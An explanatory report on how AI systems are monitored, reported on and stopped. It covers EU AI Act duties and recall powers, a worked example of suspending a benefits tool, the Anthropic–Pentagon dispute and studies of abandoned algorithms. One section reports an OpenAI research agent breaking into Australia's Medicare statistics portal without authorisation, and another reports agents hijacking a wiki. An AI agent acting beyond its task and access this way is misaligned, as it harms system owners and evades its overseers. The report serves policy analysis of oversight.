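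Grouping can also hide a fault. If omissions double to ten in the discharge instructions while the other tasks stay at five, the total rises only from 15 to 20. Chance alone produces a total of 20 or more in about 12% of weeks, but ten or more omissions in one task in only about 3%. A hospital would want to monitor both the total and each task, and Kellogg and colleagues keep separate monitoring for very risky uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no human check.

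Kellogg and colleagues do not report testing the method. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out the full list of capabilities or the right thresholds, that hospitals have limited insight into vendors' models, and that one fix may not suit every task. A hospital can also group only the tasks it runs. Company A could in principle compare information extraction in the benefit tool, the tutoring app and the bank's complaints desk, but only if its customers told it which outputs were wrong.

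### The duties in Articles 72 and 73

The EU's AI Act will require some monitoring and reporting for high-risk systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty to report serious incidents will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the July 2026 amendment changed the Act's articles.

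Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data from the police and other law-enforcement bodies.

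The provider has to write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to set a template and the plan's contents in a binding act. The amendment replaced this act with guidance, including a template, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027. This change gives Company B more freedom to decide what its plan contains and leaves it three months between the guidance and the date the duties begin.

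Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. It also excludes ordinary wrong refusals, unless they make someone seriously ill, for example, or amount to unlawful discrimination. A thousand random errors might therefore require no report, but a pattern of refusing claimants with foreign names probably would, once someone had found it.

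The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| A person's death | 10 days after awareness; a suspected link is enough |
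| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, unlawful harm to people in several EU countries) | 2 days after awareness |

A first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This requirement could be awkward with a hosted model, because Company A might replace the faulty version for its own reasons while Company B was still investigating.

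Company B would send its report to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) in the country where the incident happened. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. If fundamental rights are at stake, it also informs the public bodies that protect them. A local authority that identifies a serious incident must itself report it under Article 26, first to the provider and then to the regulator.

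The reporting route is different if one company makes both the model and the system. If Company A had built a benefit tool on its own model, it would normally report to the EU's AI Office, which would pass the information to the regulator in the company's home country. The amendment introduced this arrangement, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. In the two-company example, the national regulator may not be able to finish its investigation without information about Company A's model. It can then ask the AI Office, which must, within 30 days, supply whatever information it considers relevant.

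Regulators must protect trade secrets in the reports they receive, but Article 78 still allows them to exchange information and issue warnings. Confidentiality should therefore not prevent a regulator in one country from alerting others to a fault, though it may limit how much detail the warning contains.

Company B must also decide what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), introduced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, nearly two months after the AI Act's deadline for the guidance. The Commission asked for examples of how the duty to report incidents overlaps with other reporting rules. A company that has to report one event to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and an AI regulator may label it differently for each.

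### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics by finding a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. (According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026),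 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first gave the date as 18 July.) The agent read some program files and settings and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company therefore had the logs, but up to 54 days passed before anyone there recognised what was in them.

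OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Services Australia's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent the next few days confirming that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

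The label "security vulnerability" in OpenAI's email seems to have mattered. It describes a flaw in a website, and a tip-off inbox is a normal place to report one. But an AI agent had also broken into a government system without anyone asking it to, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the first known case in Australia. Technical staff could fix the website without senior officials learning about the agent. According to ABC News, the government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

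The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked for malicious hacking but could not readily identify a new kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reports with deadlines, covering misbehaviour by AI systems as well as cyber incidents.

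The direct damage was small, as Albanese said. Officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

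Another case supports making such reports compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. If the employees are right, the company's monitoring worked well enough, but the people who knew about the hijacking could not get the information out.

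A reporting deadline would help with that kind of delay. It would do less to shorten the period before discovery, which may have been the longest part of the Medicare delay. If the deadline is counted only from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that searches its old logs takes on duties that a rival can avoid by not searching. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to look for problems, but only in high-risk systems that they have put on the EU market or into service. It would probably not have covered an agent that OpenAI was running for its own research.

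## Powers to stop a system, and the cost of using them

Suppose the authorities do share their reports, and Company B confirms that its tool treats foster-care allowances as income. Its engineers need two weeks to fix the fault, and meanwhile somebody has to decide how much of the tool to leave running. It is still assessing 200,000 claims a day, nearly all of them correctly. The options range from correcting a single letter to disabling the tool everywhere.

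### From one letter to every copy

| Step | Who can take it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override an output | The caseworker | Seconds, once she has found the error | The tool, with the same fault, on every other claim |
| Restrict a use | The authority for its own staff, Company B within the tool, Company A for its customers | Hours or days | Every other use |
| Restore an old version | Company A, or Company B while Company A still offers that version | Minutes to about a day | The tool, with the old version's faults |
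| Suspend | The authority for itself, or either company for all its customers | Minutes | Other authorities' tools, if only one authority suspends |
| Withdraw | Company B, or a regulator by order | Days or weeks | Every copy or service that deployers already have |
| Recall | Company B, or a regulator by order | Minutes for a hosted system, much longer for copies on other people's machines | Copies that nobody can reach |

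An override protects one family, and the same fault may produce another wrong refusal tomorrow.

A restriction keeps the tool away from certain claims or purposes, and it can be written into a contract or built into the system. A contract relies on the customer to obey it, while a technical block works at once but can also stop legitimate work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example of each. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce this limit technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. In 2025, America's public health agency, the CDC, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic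 and its partners arranged suitable access.

Restoring an old version helps only if the new version introduced the fault, as it did when OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025. If the benefit tool has misread foster-care letters since its first day, every earlier version has the same fault.

An authority can suspend the tool for its own staff within minutes, but the other 199 authorities will go on using it. At the invented rates used earlier, caseworkers at each authority miss four errors a day, so one authority acting alone would prevent four of the 800 errors missed each day across the country.

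A drastic step can be faster than a limited one. Company A could cut off all its customers in minutes, whereas Company B might need days to work out which claims include a foster-care letter and send them to a person instead. In an emergency, people may choose the broadest measure simply because they can carry it out immediately.

### Where the copy runs

Company A can stop a hosted model just by refusing requests to it. But this also stops every other product that relies on the model, including the tutoring app and the bank's complaints desk, where the model may have been working well.

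The maker of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. It can delete the files from its own site, ask other sites to do the same and publish a warning. But people who already have copies can keep using them and make more, and the maker may not know who those people are. If 20,000 organisations had downloaded a faulty model and 95% of them deleted it after a recall notice, 1,000 would still have it.

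A regulator can still act against companies that build products on the model. If Company B ran its tool on an open-weight model, nobody could recall the model, but Company B could switch off the tool for all two hundred authorities. The hardest people to stop are those who run the model files themselves and want to keep using them.

A company can also lose the power to change or shut down a closed model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon or its main contractors, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies in use. To update a copy, Anthropic had to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. How much control a company has over a model therefore depends on whose computers hold the copy, as well as on whether the company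 has published the files.

A deployer benefits from having a copy of a model that nobody can recall, because the maker cannot replace it overnight or retire it at three months' notice. It might be reasonable both for an authority that deploys the model to want this security and for a regulator to want the power to recall it.

### Withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes between withdrawing a system and recalling it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. If Company B withdraws the benefit tool, no new authority can buy it, but the two hundred that already have it can keep using it unless the company recalls it. Both definitions depend on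 what a measure aims to do, so a company that asks everyone to delete an open-weight system has arguably recalled it even if many people ignore the request.

The European Commission's *Article 20* gives the provider the first duty to act. If the provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", and tell distributors and deployers. If it learns that the system also presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, working with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the regulator. Company B would therefore be the first to choose among these four measures, and it would probably lose the least business by correcting the system.

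The deployer has less choice. If an authority has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to tell Company B and the regulator without undue delay and to suspend use of the tool, with no exception for a backlog.

The word "risk" may leave some room for weighing costs. The Act takes the word's meaning from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if the possible harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose. A head of service could argue that four uncaught errors in 1,000 claims are acceptable, and a regulator could disagree.

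The national regulator's procedure, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, has several stages:

1. If the regulator has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. The company must act on every affected system that it has supplied in the EU.
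3. If the company does not do enough, the regulator provisionally restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

Fifteen working days is fairly quick for a regulator, but the benefit tool would make another 12,000 uncaught errors in that time. Article 79 also sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first. (Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.)

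A regulator can also stop a high-risk system over its paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, the regulator first tells the provider to correct failings such as a missing declaration of conformity or registration, or unavailable technical documentation. If the failing persists, the regulator must restrict or ban supply of the system, or ensure it is withdrawn or recalled. The regulator does not have to show that the system harmed anyone, so this may be the easier way to act against a company that will not document how its tool works.

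If one company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office usually regulates the system in place of the national regulator. The EU's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait four months to learn whether it will.

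In the two-company example, the national regulator supervises Company B's benefit tool and could remove it from the national market. It could not order Company A to withdraw the model, because only the European Commission supervises the model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

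### What applies already

The European Commission (2025) gives the first two dates below, and the European Union's amendment sets or confirms the later ones.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and its first bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Regulators' powers under Articles 79 and 83, and the Commission's under Article 93 |
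| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 14, 20 and 26, for the uses in Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI connected with the products in Annex I, such as medical devices |
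| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Regulators could therefore order a recall before most of the duties whose breach could justify one applied to companies. A regulator could examine the benefit tool today, but the detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to Company B. For now, the regulator's clearest grounds for action would be a banned practice or a breach of the Act's transparency rules.

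The benefit tool may have even longer. If Company B put it on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply before August 2030 unless its design changes significantly. The amendment does not make clear whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. If so, the authorities could become legally required to suspend a risky tool because Company A had replaced the model overnight.

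These dates don't prevent an authority from suspending the tool voluntarily, and regulators can also use other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

### What a day's suspension costs

An authority that depends on the tool cannot suspend it without delaying claims. In the example, each authority's caseworkers have about 2,000 minutes a day for this work, enough to check 1,000 of the tool's assessments at two minutes each. Deciding a claim without the tool takes five minutes, so they would finish 400 a day and leave 600 waiting.

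Across two hundred authorities, a one-day suspension delays 120,000 claims and prevents the 800 errors that caseworkers would have missed. The break-even point, B, is

B = (N − h) ÷ (u × N) = (1,000 − 400) ÷ (0.004 × 1,000) = 150

where N is the number of claims each authority receives in a day, h is the number its staff can decide by hand, and u is the share of claims that the tool gets wrong and caseworkers miss. The suspension is worthwhile only if one uncaught error is more than 150 times as bad as one delay.

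Whether an error is that bad depends on what happens to the family afterwards. If they win an appeal after three weeks, they have waited 15 working days for their money, comparable to 15 one-day delays. If they never appeal, or lose their home before the appeal succeeds, the harm may be much more than 150 times as great.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

- The fault may be more serious. If the tool got 10% of claims wrong, caseworkers at each authority would miss 40 errors a day and B would fall to 15.
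- The repair may not be ready. If the tool returns with the same fault and processes the 600 waiting claims, it will make some of the same errors a day later. The suspension then prevents only 320 errors across the country, and B rises to 375.
- People make mistakes too. If caseworkers get 1% of claims wrong when they decide by hand, they make four errors in 400 claims, and the suspension does not reduce the number of errors at all.
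- Delays accumulate. Over n days, the claims left waiting each night add up to 300n(n + 1) claim-days of delay at each authority, while the suspension prevents only 4n errors. B, which now compares an error with one claim-day of delay, is 75(n + 1), or 825 for a ten-day suspension.

After ten days, each authority would also have 6,000 claims waiting. Its caseworkers could only just keep up with new claims before the suspension, so clearing the backlog once the tool was back in use would take 200 hours of overtime.

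The calculation treats all claimants alike, which is sometimes unacceptable. If the tool wrongly refuses people because of their ethnic origin, shorter waits for everyone else do not justify leaving it on.

### How a fallback changes the answer

A fallback is whatever an organisation can use in place of a system it has stopped. It can greatly reduce the losses from a suspension, or let people take a smaller step than suspension. These figures cover one day at all two hundred authorities and again exclude errors in work done by hand.

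| Response | Claims delayed | Uncaught errors prevented | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the tool with existing staff | 120,000 | 800 | 150 |
| Suspend it, with enough extra staff at each authority to decide 900 claims by hand | 20,000 | 800 | 25 |
| Leave it on, but decide the 100 riskiest claims at each authority by hand | 30,000 | 640 | about 47 |
| Restore an old version that gets 0.5% of claims wrong | 0 | 400 | 0 |

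The third row assumes that 100 of each authority's 1,000 claims contain a document that the tool often misreads, and that these claims account for eight of its ten daily errors. Deciding these claims by hand takes 500 minutes, which leaves caseworkers enough time to check 750 of the other 900 assessments. With five more hours of staff time, the authority could check the remaining 150 on the same day without delaying anyone. This restriction would prevent most of the errors with far less extra staff time or delay than a full suspension, but only if Company B knows which documents the tool often misreads.

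Authorities need to prepare these options in advance, in a continuity plan that explains how work will continue without the tool. The plan should name the person who may suspend the tool, so that staff don't lose time finding out who can authorise it. It should also say which claims to decide first. If caseworkers use their 400 decisions on people who have no other income or face eviction, the same 600 delays will do less harm.

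Caseworkers also need practice at deciding claims by hand. If lack of practice slows them from five minutes a claim to eight, they will finish 250 claims a day instead of 400, and the break-even point will rise from 150 to about 188. Company B can keep a second company's model ready. Different models often make similar mistakes, so it should first test that model on old claims with known answers.

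Sharing a reserve team between authorities would save money, but it works badly when they all use the same tool. An authority needs about seven extra people to decide all its claims by hand, so a team of seven could cover one authority whose computers had failed. A fault in the shared tool could force all two hundred authorities to suspend it on the same day, and together they would need more than 1,300 extra people.

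### GPT-4o, retired in stages

A company can withdraw a model it hosts from all users, and the timing matters a lot to people who rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after paying users objected. It removed the model for good in February 2026.

OpenAI was replacing an older product rather than carrying out a legal recall, but the effect on customers is the same because they can't keep a copy. The first removal failed even though OpenAI offered a newer model, GPT-5, as a substitute. Some users evidently did not accept it, which suggests that a model's developer may be a poor judge of whether a fallback is good enough. The second removal lasted. Users had had about six months to try other models by then, although this may not be the only reason.

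For a firm like Company B, the API shutdown on 14 January 2027 matters more. OpenAI gave customers 92 days to choose a replacement, test it and redo any fine-tuning. If Company B finished in time, no claimant would notice. If it finished five working days late and the tool was off for those days, the overnight waits would add up to 1.8 million claim-days across the two hundred authorities. The tool would make no errors while it was off, but preventing errors would not be the reason for the gap.

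### The order to stop using Claude

In the second case, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

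Agencies stopped using Anthropic's models at very different speeds, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration suspended them the same day on the shared AI platform it runs for the government. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". With a continuity plan, it could have done that work before the order. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal in a memo dated 5 March.

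The Pentagon was therefore prepared to keep Claude for months even though it described it as a threat to national security. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The delay does not prove that the stated fear was false, because an organisation may reasonably decide that a system is too risky to keep permanently but too useful to switch off immediately. The California judge, Rita Lin, had stronger reasons to doubt the Pentagon's fear. The day after the Pentagon's formal designation, one of its senior officials told Anthropic that they were "very close" to an agreement, and the government later discussed using another of the company's models.

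The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company had no access to the deployed copies. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also considered future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer with its own copy is therefore protected from a sudden cut-off but still needs the company for improvements.

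The courts also disagreed on whether the government should have tried milder measures. Under the law at issue in California, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin observed that the government's record did not show which milder measures it had considered. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the wider ban was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

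On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every way each main contractor might use Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that Congress had not meant the law to cover a company that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

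In April, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts while other agencies could keep working with the company. The 180-day period for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems ended on 1 September. But on 25 September, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" the models. This wording suggests that the removal was taking longer than planned.

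On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to use Claude again, and by then its staff may have rebuilt their work around another company's model.

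## How harmful systems are discontinued and what remains afterwards

The dispute over Claude was between a supplier and a powerful customer. Other systems are discontinued because people they have harmed, or might harm, campaign against them. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 such campaigns, against systems that included chatbots, hiring software, facial recognition and programs that allocate benefits. At the time of writing, 24 of the campaigns had ended in abandonment, and the other 16 systems were still in use. The researchers define abandonment as a decision, by somebody with power over a system, to stop developing, deploying or using it because of the harm it does or could do. If Company B discontinued the benefit tool only to save money, that would not count as abandonment.

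The researchers built a timeline for each campaign from news reports, court documents and social media posts, and sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign can skip a phase or return to one, and the pace varies widely. America's National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving dieting advice. Pittsburgh, by contrast, ran a predictive-policing trial for 20 months before the public learned about it.

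### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In the discovery phase, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay carers who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), 47% of those on the programme lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden with advanced dementia, went from 46 hours a week to 35. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Legal Aid's lawyer Kevin De Liban remembers severely disabled patients calling "en masse", some with bedsores because nobody was there to turn them.

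Diagnosis is the search for evidence of what the system does and why. Patients could see that their hours of care had fallen, but it took a lawsuit to uncover one of the causes. The vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020).

Dissemination brings the evidence to a wider public. Johnson and colleagues partly credit press coverage, along with the patients and their lawyers, for ending the algorithm's use. In the dialogue phase the owner has to answer its critics, which in Arkansas happened mostly in court. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had not given patients adequate notice of how it now set their hours. In January 2017, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, seven patients sued in a state court. They alleged that they had lost 43% of their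 hours on average. That November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected only those seven patients (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) summarises the ruling).

The decision phase settles whether the owner repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using RUGs for anyone, because it had not told the public enough about the change before adopting it. He did not rule on whether the algorithm was accurate or fair. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the state then adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using RUGs. Griffen suspended that rule and held the state in contempt of court, though the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The department then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and on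 8 October Griffen lifted the ban. By then almost 2,400 people were waiting for a decision on their applications, and more than 2,800 were overdue for an annual assessment.

De Liban had argued that the state could simply let nurses decide again. A federal official told the state it could not, according to another report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

In the death phase, the owner moves on from the system and people seek redress for what it did. Arkansas replaced its RUGs algorithm with another, ARIA. Since January 2019, a nurse from the company Optum has asked each applicant a set of questions, and ARIA has used the answers to sort applicants into tiers that determine whether they qualify. The campaign counts as one of the 24 abandonments, and RUGs did end, but a ruling about public notice could only govern how the state adopted an algorithm and could not stop it from using one.

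ARIA was worse than RUGs for some people. Ginger Elder's hours had risen in each of the three years under RUGs. In March 2019 the state found her ineligible under ARIA, and she went two months without any services, according to the plaintiffs' account in *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021). According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by campaigners who sued the state, ARIA found 30% of people ineligible.

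Elder and two others won a $460,000 settlement, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Each received $120,000, and the remaining $100,000 went towards legal costs. Johnson and colleagues treat this money as reparation for RUGs, but the lawsuit concerned cuts that the state made under ARIA while the plaintiffs' appeals were pending. The settlement also changed the appeals procedure, which may be more useful than the money. People who appeal in time now keep their care until the appeal is over unless they opt out, which protects them whatever method the state uses next.

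### Why some systems end in days and others in years

Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were discontinued quickly with those that took longer, and identified seven factors. One is whether the people harmed use the system themselves. Consumer products were discontinued faster than systems that organisations apply to other people, because users know the product exists and can complain or stop using it. Public notice also matters, because people cannot oppose a system they have never heard of. Critics also need access to the system, or a way to examine its effects without access. When Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm, legal-aid groups and researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in the assessment for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate the cuts before the state made any.

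Visibility also helps to get harmful systems discontinued. Oregon's child-welfare department had spent four years on a pilot that scored the risk of maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. The owner's reason for wanting the system, which Johnson and colleagues call the "value proposition", matters too. If a vendor openly promises landlords that its software will raise rents, tenants have something definite to argue against.

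The remaining two factors are dependence and the law. Removing a chatbot usually disrupts nothing else, while officials who lose a benefits algorithm have to find another way to make every decision. An explicit ban takes less time and money than a lawsuit under laws that weren't written for algorithms. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over a similar care algorithm. Vendors seldom pay for the harm, so losing one customer may give them little reason to change the product.

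The benefit tool would be hard to end on almost all of these counts. The claimants it assesses are not its customers, and many do not know that software assessed them. No outsider can test the tool at will, and two hundred authorities have built their work around it.

### What the samples can and cannot show

The 24 abandonments out of 40 cases are not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues did not sample cases at random. They chose cases to cover many fields, preferred those with enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had given it up, so the predictive-policing program PredPol counts, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

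The need for documents also made the sample very unlikely to include companies that quietly switched off a bad system, without a campaign or a news story, so the cases cannot show how often that happens. The comparison is qualitative, so it cannot separate one factor from another. For example, a shocking harm may both attract reporters and persuade the owner to act, making press coverage appear to cause a shutdown that would have happened anyway. Few owners explained their decisions in public, and the researchers suspect that some had other motives, such as pressure from shareholders.

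A study of public services points to a more mundane cause. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, searched the web and asked experts for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61, and recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
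|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Officials acted on doubts about effectiveness more than twice as often as on their own concerns about privacy or fairness. Campaigners who want a council to drop the benefit tool might therefore do well to show that it gets claims wrong as well as treating people unjustly. But when governments stopped systems already in use, they usually did so after outside pressure or formal scrutiny. Of these 31 cases, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. Another 18 of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, so there may have been no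 system to stop. Because Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, they could not compare them with similar ones that stayed in use.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to identify how people had responded to 1,060 incidents of harm from a public repository called AIAAIC. Those responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). Companies and others removed content or recalled a product in 121, changed the design in 112 and compensated someone in 65. They discontinued a product or feature in only 47 (4.4%). Redesign was more than twice as common as discontinuation, though one incident could involve both.

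The count of 47 is uncertain. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample, and errors distort a count more when the event is rare. If the model had wrongly reported a discontinuation in 2% of the other incidents, about 20 of the 47 would be mistakes. The repository also relies mostly on news stories, so it may miss features that companies dropped without announcing it. But the gap between 4% here and 60% in Johnson's sample is far too wide for coding errors to explain. It comes mainly from where the researchers looked, since most incidents never lead to a campaign to end the system.

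### Repair or abandonment

Repairing a system means keeping it in use while changing the model, its instructions or the rules around it. The company Epic repaired its sepsis program, which had missed two-thirds of cases. According to Johnson and colleagues, Epic changed both the program's inputs and the outcome it predicted, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records. This was a sensible response to critics who wanted better sepsis warnings.

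Supporters of abandonment hold that some systems should not exist in any form. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn resisted their landlord's plan to use facial recognition to control entry to the building. Greater accuracy would not have satisfied tenants who did not want to be watched at all, because it would have made the surveillance more effective. Johnson and colleagues make the same argument about surveillance generally, and add that a better system may speed up imprisonment or the separation of families. They also point out that a system's owner often decides what counts as a flaw. A police force can fix a gap in accuracy between groups and declare the problem solved while its critics are still asking why it has the system.

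Repairing a system can also postpone the decision to discontinue it. Many of the owners in Johnson's sample tried to repair a system before giving it up. Xiao and colleagues recount that Microsoft tried several times to fix its chatbot Tay, which kept producing offensive messages, before shutting it down permanently.

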